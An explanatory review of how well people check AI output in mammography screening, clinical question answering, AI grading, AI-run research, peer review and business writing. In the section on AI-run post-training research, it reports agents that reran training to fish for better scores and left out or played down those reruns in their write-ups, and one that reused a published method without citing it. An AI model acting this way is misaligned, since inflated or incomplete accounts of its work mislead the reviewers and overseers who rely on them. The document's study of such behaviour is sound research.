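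Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, and standard reading found 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI screening found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

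The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

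Some of those women benefited from an earlier diagnosis of a cancer that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until a later screen. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their tumour would never have harmed them. The trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Even so, the reduction in radiologists' reading is a considerable benefit on its own, because it was large and came with no detectable increase in cancers that were missed at screening and found over the next two years.

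### How the same tool can mislead readers and improve screening

Dratsch and Taib measured what happens to readers when an AI system is wrong, while the trial measured the net result over all women. If m is the share of cancers that the system misses, the change in the readers' sensitivity is

(1 − m) × gain on cancers it marks − m × loss on cancers it misses

In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers lost 32 points on the cancers the AI missed. The system that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used missed 31% of cancers, so with the same loss, readers would need to gain more than 14 points on the cancers it marked to find more cancers overall. If the system missed only 10%, a gain of 4 points would be enough. A screening programme can therefore improve overall even if AI does great harm to some women. The trial's overall result can't show how many of the interval cancers a radiologist would have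 found without AI.

Sorting the mammograms by risk may also have helped. Grouping the riskier ones makes cancers more common among them, and readers then tend to flag more. The trial didn't separate this effect from that of the marks. Sorting also makes cancer even rarer in the low-risk group, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram and the AI system has already found little. Automation bias and the prevalence effect both make a cancer there easier to miss. If a programme wanted to check its readers with seeded errors, the low-risk group would be the best place for them.

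The record of earlier software is a reason to keep checking. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit. The Swedish evidence for the new systems is much stronger because it comes from a randomised trial. But the trial provides little evidence of how readers will perform after many years with AI, when their unaided skill may have changed.

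It also doesn't show that less experienced readers could take over. Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists, so general radiologists using AI might well find enough cancers. False alarms are the greater worry, given how easily the aneurysm program swayed novices. Radiologists with the specificity seen in the Swedish trial call back about 15 healthy women per 1,000 for tests. Less experienced readers would double that number if they wrongly called back another 15.

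## Clinical questions: doctors shown a language model's answer and its sources

Software for reading mammograms marks a spot on an image. A language model's answer to a clinical question can come with more information, such as passages from guidelines and textbooks. A doctor who doesn't know the answer can at least read them and see whether they support what the model wrote.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use source passages shown with a language model's answer. Their assistant, CORA, searches guidelines and a dermatology textbook and bases its answer on what it finds. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each took 16 multiple-choice exam questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with up to five passages. They marked each passage as supporting the answer or not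 and decided whether to change their own answer. The invitation to the study did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

### Right answers gained and lost

Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. As a group, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

In 171 decisions, the doctor's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The doctor switched in 110 of them (64.3%, the relative AI reliance). In another 48, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%, the relative self-reliance) and gave it up in the other 17 (35%). In the same two situations, the pathologists who read lung tissue with an AI model gave up their own answers at almost the same rates, 59% and 35%.

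Only 17 of the 23 lost answers came from wrong advice. In the other six, the doctor abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given, so deference can't explain those losses.

Some of the improvement might have come from thinking about the question again, since the study had no comparison group that did only that. But this seems to have contributed little, because in the 44 decisions where both the doctor and CORA were wrong, no doctor reached the right answer on the second attempt. This is weak evidence, since those questions were probably harder and the wrong advice may have discouraged further thought.

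Accuracy rose at every level of experience. Twenty of the doctors had finished their specialist training at least ten years earlier, 13 had finished four to nine years earlier, eight had finished one to three years earlier, two had finished within the past year and three were still in training. The gains in accuracy don't show which group was best at resisting wrong advice. That can be tested only on the 48 decisions where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and about one decision per doctor is too few to compare the groups.

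Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found in an experiment that physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI system gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Resistance to the bad advice grew with time in clinical practice. By contrast, doctors in Chanda's study gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA wrongly contradicted them.

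### When a passage seems to support the answer

How the doctors judged the passages made a large difference to what they did next.

| Doctor's view of the passages | Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched | Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors who saw no support for the model's answer in the source passage gave up their own answer in 34% of the cases where they should have and 8% of the cases where they shouldn't have. For doctors who saw support, the corresponding figures were 77% and 65%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Doctors persuaded by a passage therefore showed little sign of being able to tell good advice from bad.

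Chanda and colleagues think the trouble comes from passages on the right topic that don't settle the question. A passage might confirm that a drug works for a disease, but not that doctors should try it first. To notice the gap, a doctor has to read carefully and also know which other treatments the passage leaves open.

Trusting the passages was still sensible on average. Three doctors rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where most of them saw support, compared with 65.8% of the rest. Even when a doctor saw no support and only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 50 cases and the doctor in 25. Someone who always switched to CORA's answer would have been right more often than these doctors in both rows of the table, but the doctors had no way to recognise the cases where switching was a mistake.

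The figures on wrong advice are based on only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals for keeping the right answer are 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

A bigger problem is that the study didn't randomly assign how well the passages supported the answers. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Although they were told to ignore whether they believed it, doctors who already doubted their own answers might have read a vague passage more generously than doctors who felt sure. Doubt would then explain both the ratings and the switches, even if the passages persuaded nobody. Testing this would require pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, passages that merely match the topic, and no passages at all. Chanda and colleagues propose roughly this experiment.

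They also write that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That holds only if the exam key is right. If guidelines have changed since the question was written, a current passage could support an answer that is wrong according to the key.

CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an older open model that the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. When CORA used GPT-5, it answered 93.0% of a larger set of exam questions correctly. A stronger model would mislead doctors less often, though its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. The doctors also saw only questions for which CORA had rated its sources sufficient, which were fewer than half of the full collection. Nobody has measured what doctors would do with the more limited evidence CORA finds for the rest.

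### Whether doctor and model together beat the model

Early trials gave doctors a chatbot but no special way to check its answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 that randomly gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4. All 50 could use their normal reference sources. They had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose one, and proposed next steps. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to how well they did. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, did much better than either group.

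The same group's next trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, examined decisions about patients' care. According to a review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 doctors worked through five cases, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points while adding about two minutes per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that the doctors using GPT-4 still did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

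In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the six diagnostic cases with a customised GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and criticised both. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, but neither outscored the model.

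| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure follows from the counts above, which imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. In Everett's trial, the difference between the doctors and the model was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 30 model answers, so the trial doesn't show that they were equally good. Years of experience made no significant difference to the doctors' scores.

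Everett and colleagues also found that the model's second opinion was often not independent. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view. Yet when the prompt already contained the doctor's answers, the model's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor can therefore get a more independent second opinion by leaving their own diagnoses out of the prompt.

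*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations to test how they affected diagnoses.

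Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound recommendations in its set, it got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations. But every doctor in the trial had AI recommendations, so the trial can't show how many of those cases they would have got wrong without any.

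This is also the only trial here in which the doctors probably did better than the advice they received. If each planted error made the model's first-choice diagnosis wrong, someone who copied every recommendation would have been right at most half the time. The doctors were right in about three-quarters of the cases, so they must have rejected or ignored much of the bad advice.

A follow-up suggests that a better cue can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training used six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, again with errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial tested the two cues together, so either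 could be responsible. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves.

### What the doctor adds

Emanuel and colleagues argue in a JAMA article (summarised in August 2026 by epocrates, a medical information service) that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with AI on five basic cognitive tasks. The trials give this view some support. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of this kind in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and likewise found that adding a person did not consistently improve on AI alone.

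By Chanda's counts, the doctors in that study ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 where CORA was right. Accepting all of CORA's answers would have produced 36 more right answers. For the doctors' review to be worthwhile, the errors they prevented would have to be about 2.2 times as harmful, on average, as the ones they added. That could be true in a hospital, but there is no way to tell from exam questions.

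The doctors' first answers may have been more useful than their final ones. CORA was wrong at most 8.5% of the time when a doctor's first answer matched its own, and at least 22% of the time when the two differed. More than half of CORA's errors were therefore on questions where the two disagreed, even though the doctors alone were less accurate than CORA. A clinic could send every disagreement to a second doctor, but would then have to recheck at least 30% of the questions. This would help only if the second doctor judged the disagreements better than the first.

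Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Goh and colleagues point out that their trial did not test interviewing a patient or gathering data, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the information. A model that does well with a good summary may do badly with a poor one, and writing a good one takes clinical skill. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the assistant made suggestions during live simulated consultations, while doctors were still gathering information. That is probably harder than working from a finished summary, so a score of 92% on written cases may not carry over to real consultations.

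*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, reports that randomised evaluations in routine care have begun to show that clinicians make better decisions with AI support. These evaluations are more realistic, but evidence that AI helps clinicians doesn't show whether clinicians improve on the AI's answers.

The scoring may also favour the model. In the trials by Goh and Everett, much of the score came from listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, so a doctor who recognised the disease but wrote down only the decisive finding would score lower than a model that listed everything. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Everett and colleagues, explains that only the final diagnosis had a preset right answer and that the graders used their own expert opinion for the rest.

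### How often the experts agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) measured how much doctors disagree when they judge AI answers. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of medical conversations for testing models. In one part of it, 186 doctors made 60,896 judgements of whether an AI answer met a given criterion. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

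Some agreement happens by luck. The doctors passed 77% of the answers, so two people who passed answers at random at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of the time. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For HealthBench, κ is roughly 1 − 22.5/35.4, or 0.36, which is well below what a dependable answer key would need.

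Differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in ratings, so a few unusually strict doctors did not cause the disagreement. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers but split on borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study that found the same pattern in pathologists reading breast biopsies, who agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% for borderline abnormal cells.

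Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that the doctors would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer cases should therefore improve the answer keys, but not by much, because these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### AI judges with and without an answer key

Expert grading is expensive and inconsistent, so researchers increasingly ask AI models to do it. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five AI judges with six clinicians in Rwanda. Both groups rated answers to community health workers' questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The six clinicians were senior doctors with at least three years of clinical experience, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*.

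An AI judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched them on four of the 11 criteria, and combining several models raised this to five. An AI rating cost about 12 cents at most, compared with about nine dollars for a doctor's. But the AI ratings for potential demographic bias were nearly worthless, because almost all the AI judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the local doctors saw problems in some of them.

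On other criteria, a mismatch with the clinicians doesn't prove that the AI judge was wrong, because the clinicians' average agreement with one another was only κ = 0.32. They also tended to favour answers from fellow clinicians, while several of the models strongly favoured longer answers. The researchers gave the models simple instructions without Rwandan guidelines or information about local disease patterns, and adding those might improve agreement with the clinicians.

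AI judges did much better in South Africa, where they had an answer to compare with. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used 300 real hospital cases. For each, two specialists studied the full record separately and then agreed on a diagnosis. Three AI models received that diagnosis and the specialists' reasoning, and scored other diagnoses against them. A second human panel also scored the diagnoses, using the same information. The models were stricter than the specialists, but their combined scores came closer to the specialists' ranking of the diagnoses than the second panel's scores did.

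The second panel also rated 16.7% of the dangerous diagnoses as much safer than the first panel had, compared with 4.2% for the AI jury. But the second panel rescored only 30 diagnoses, so its 16.7% represents at most two mistakes, too few to establish that the AI jury has a large advantage.

The two studies differ in many ways, but the answer key probably explains much of the contrast. In South Africa, specialists had already worked out the diagnoses, so the models only had to compare one diagnosis with another. In Rwanda, the models had to determine without such a key what a good answer for a local health worker would be. If that is right, AI judges can save experts many hours of grading, but someone with clinical expertise still has to write the key.

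The experts who write and apply the key also make mistakes. In one South African case, the specialist panel marked a diagnosis as dangerous because they mistakenly thought it left out tuberculosis. The researchers found the error when they looked at cases where an AI judge had disagreed with the panel.

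## Scientific and statistical research done by AI agents

The South African specialists could write an answer key because they had each patient's full hospital record. A new empirical study has no such key because nobody knows the answer yet. No program can confirm that a study's conclusion follows from its data in the way that Lean can confirm the steps of a proof. A reviewer can rerun the code to see whether it produces the same numbers, but it can do so even when the study is badly designed or its conclusion goes far beyond the evidence.

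### A result that reproduces and is still wrong

Suppose an AI agent is looking for a better way to train language models. It trains one model with the old method and 20 with a new one, then reports the best of the 20. Each model's score depends partly on chance. If scores average 60% with a standard deviation of one point under both methods, the new method makes no difference. Yet the best of its 20 models will score about 61.9% on average, compared with about 60% for the one model trained with the old method.

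The chance that the useless method appears to win is

n / (n + 1)

where n is the number of runs with the new method, because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to come out on top. With 20 runs, the chance is about 95%.

A reviewer who tests the winning model on the same questions will get the same score. The code works and the table is accurate, but the comparison is unfair. To notice this, the reviewer has to know how many runs there were and why that number matters. If the write-up doesn't mention the other 19 runs, even an expert could discover the problem only by finding the agent's records or training several models with each method.

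### Rerunning published studies

In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams to test how much AI helps people check published social science. Some teams worked without AI, some had an AI assistant, and the rest let an AI system lead with as little guidance as possible. Teams without AI reproduced published results as often as those with an assistant, and both did far better than the AI-led teams. The final version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), reports a 37% reproduction rate for AI working on its own.

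Brodeur and colleagues report that teams without AI also found the most major errors. Teams with an assistant found significantly fewer, though still 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. Because assignment was random, the teams with an assistant are unlikely to have had weaker researchers. They may have spent time on prompts instead of reading the code. They may also have assumed that the assistant had covered some of the work, much as radiologists searched a mammogram slightly less when the software had missed a cancer.

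The AI systems in this experiment are now well out of date. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention their other work, which found that current models reproduce published research far better than models did two years ago. The 37% is therefore probably much too low for today's models. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of teams, so we don't know whether people with a current assistant would still find fewer major errors than people without one. A better assistant would find more errors, but people using it would also have more reason to stop looking for errors themselves.

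### Research graded by people who had already done it

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could answer an open research question. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the "personas" that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

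The agents did all of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed servers and supplied code to reproduce every result, so a reviewer who only reran the code would probably have found few problems. But the original authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

In the detection paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of this kind would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question for months, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The persona paper relied on a small set of character traits that the agent appeared to have picked by hand, and on a measure that may have assumed part of what it was supposed to show.

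Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts, and their reviews are partial evidence of whether someone who knew less about these questions would have noticed the problems. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, raised many of the same objections. For instance, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work. A reader with good statistical training could have seen that too, without months of work on the question.

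But the AI reviewer listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them as about equally important. It added caveats and narrowed its claims when it should have started again. The reviewer also gave mostly "Weak Reject" ratings, which suggest that a paper is close to the standard. Another AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts.

Other objections required more knowledge. Nguyen recognised that parts of the detection paper repeated specific earlier work, which a reader new to the field would have had to search for. But nobody needed expertise to see that the papers were hard to read and over the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. If an agent wrote clearly and followed the rules, a less informed reader would have fewer reasons to be suspicious, even if the research were just as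 weak.

Kirgis and colleagues did not ask blind reviewers to read the papers, so they don't know how many would have accepted them. They cite two experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors may have been too harsh, since they knew an AI system had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions. They were also co-authors of the study. Still, the scores of 1 and 2 are low enough that correcting for a good deal of bias would not make either paper acceptable. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent failed in much the same way.

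### A withheld result as ground truth

Expert grades depend on what the graders think good research looks like. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test with a numerical standard. Their institute, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better technique for post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen that paper.

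The agents did not have to rediscover SDPO. They could use any new method, and the test measured how much of the human improvement it achieved:

share of human gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

The baseline is a strong existing method. If it scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent's method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the human gain. The withheld result shows that an improvement of this size was possible. Without it, a reviewer could not tell whether an agent that found nothing had searched badly or there was nothing to find.

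GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's didn't improve performance. Sol's method made training much slower, so Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time. A reviewer who didn't know to make that adjustment would have put Sol's figure at 35%, more than twice as high.

Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, which is the error in the example above. In its own records, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns at all. Even an expert could not have discovered Sol's reruns from the write-up alone, but a reviewer with the records and a basic knowledge of statistics could have found them.

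Sol had behaved better in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Its task there was to write a good paper, while Epoch AI asked it to beat a score. A numerical target may encourage this kind of inflation, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show that.

A withheld result also stops being useful once models have learned it. Epoch AI tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and its write-up gave no source for the method. A reviewer who had never heard of SDPO could easily have thought the model invented it. Even so, none of the newer models matched the original result.

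The institute has since tried even newer models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard the institute expects of its employees. Such tasks need judges who know what good work in that job looks like, though they don't need a secret answer.

### AI systems as reviewers of other people's papers

AI systems seem to be much better at finding some kinds of error than at doing original research. In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released a comparison of 15 models with human reviewers of medical papers. Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* explains that the human results came from a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read clinical trial papers without knowing that researchers had planted errors in them. The reviewers found about 27%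 of the errors, while the models found 53% to 96%.

The models might have seen the 2008 papers in training, so Rust's team also used randomised trials published in 2026. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that these trials contained the same 14 types of error and that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99% of the serious errors. The models took 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per review on average. Two other AI models scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told which model had written each one.

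Because the errors were planted, nobody has to argue about whether they are real. But neither account reports how many of the models' other criticisms were false, and an answer key that lists only planted errors can't show this. A model could find 96% of the planted errors by criticising almost everything. The human figure is also a low standard, since it is 18 years old and comes from people who had no reason to expect planted errors.

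*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) provides better evidence on false alarms. Four models reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%). One model did this for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so an editor would learn nothing from the second model's recommendation. When Hamroun then planted one flaw in each article, the weakest model found 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest found 60.5%.

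These detection rates are much lower than those in Rust's study, perhaps partly because the studies used different kinds of flaws. Rust's team used a fixed set of errors that recur in clinical trials, such as faulty randomisation. Hamroun planted flaws specific to each article's field, which are harder to find with a general checklist. The studies also differed in their models and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

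Some of the 605 harsh reviews may have been right, because published papers contain real errors. Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, describe a project whose first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity in published trials. Twenty-six clinical guidelines had cited the flawed trials. Experts would have to check the reviews' criticisms one by one to find out which were correct, so Hamroun's figures are better read as a warning about inconsistency than as a false-alarm rate.

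People who compare whole peer reviews often prefer those written by AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI's better on every measure they could construct. 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) reports that the comparison covered 124 papers and that three former journal editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 blind comparisons. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that an AI judge also preferred the AI reviews in most cases. The editors' choices are stronger evidence, because an AI judge may share the AI reviewer's mistakes. But an editor can prefer a thorough review without checking whether each criticism is correct.

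Other comparisons of AI and human reviews had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### What experts would look for instead

AI review will probably replace experts in finding familiar mistakes before it replaces them in deciding which mistakes matter. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers had already raised many of the objections that led the original authors to reject the papers. The experts mainly contributed by recognising that a few of those objections were fatal. A longer list of criticisms may not be much help to a reader who can't tell which ones are fatal.

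How much expert time this saves depends heavily on false alarms. If an editor asked an expert to read every paper for which the AI recommended major revision or rejection, the expert would still read three in four at Hamroun's average rate, even though top journals had already accepted all of those papers. The expert might need less time for each paper, but would also have to check criticisms that turned out to be wrong.

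AI review could also make experts less thorough. Brodeur's teams found fewer major errors with an AI assistant than without one, and a reviewer who starts from an AI-generated list may not look for anything that isn't on it. Journals could test this by planting errors that the AI review missed, then comparing how many of them experts find with and without the review.

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. The argument is partly about responsibility, so better error detection alone would not answer it.

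When an AI agent has done the research, reviewers should also check details that a finished paper often omits, such as how many times the agent ran an experiment and which hypotheses it dropped. Reviewers used to rely largely on the researchers' honesty and the quality of their notes for this information. They can now get it directly from an agent's logs, and someone with basic statistical training can count the runs. That would leave the specialist more time to judge whether the experiment was worth doing and whether someone else had already done it.

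## Business and financial analysis: reviewers outside their own field

An economist could count an AI agent's training runs as well as a machine-learning researcher could, but other checks require knowledge of the subject. Even the novices who analysed compiled programs had about two years' experience in the field. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that many executives expect AI to let employees without such experience take on the work of specialists in other departments. Much of that work would be reviewing, because the AI would write a draft and the employee would decide what to keep.

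### One task for three kinds of employee

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested this idea at IG, a British online trading company whose web analysts write articles about investing for its website. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the experiment involved 78 employees. Twelve were web analysts and 26 were marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the analysts did but had not written such articles. The other 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists.

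Each person first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, IG's own generative AI tools. IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average grades for the plans.

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
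|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and better than the analysts did without it. But the technologists' articles scored about 13% lower than the other groups' and no better than the articles technologists wrote without AI. (Harvard Business Review reports scores of 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand reports 3.42 with AI, a trivial difference.) Across all participants, writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 minutes without it.

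In interviews afterwards, some technologists said they had treated the article like technical documentation. Candelon and Bojinov report that these technologists cut what looked like marketing spin, removed calls to action, and made their articles too short to do well in search engines. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" According to Harvard Business Review, many others pasted in the AI's suggestions unchanged because they could not judge how to adapt them.

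It matters which of these habits lowered the grades. If an unedited draft would have scored about 3.9, the technologists who pasted it did not lower their grades by doing so, and a company could get good articles from outsiders by telling them not to edit the draft. If it would have scored about 3.4, the analysts and marketers added half a point by editing. Grading some unedited drafts would help settle this, although the marketers may also have got better drafts by asking for the right things.

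The result for the marketers is less certain than it looks because the groups were small. If half of each group had AI, the marketers' average of 3.92 comes from 13 people and the analysts' 3.96 from only six. If grades within a group had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the true gap between the two groups could be as much as 0.6 points in either direction, which is larger than the measured gap between marketers and technologists.

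The researchers attribute the pattern to "knowledge distance", how far a person's background is from the knowledge a task requires. This explanation is reasonable, but the distance also depends on the kind of mistake the reviewer needs to catch. The executives graded the articles for clarity and competent writing, so the standard was their own idea of a good article. One data scientist removed large parts of a draft because he preferred "clear and direct" articles, and some of IG's readers might have agreed with him. He might also have been better than a marketer at noticing a wrong number, a skill these grades were not designed to measure.

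### Consultants misled in their own field

A marketer can spot a dull opening by reading the article. A reviewer can find other mistakes only by checking the source material, and even people who know the field well can miss them. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

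About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and complete up to 18 related tasks, such as dividing customers into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and got grades 30% to 34% higher. Consultants who had done worse on an initial test gained the most.

The other half advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply gave it the instructions and the files.

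| Group | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with guidance on using it | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

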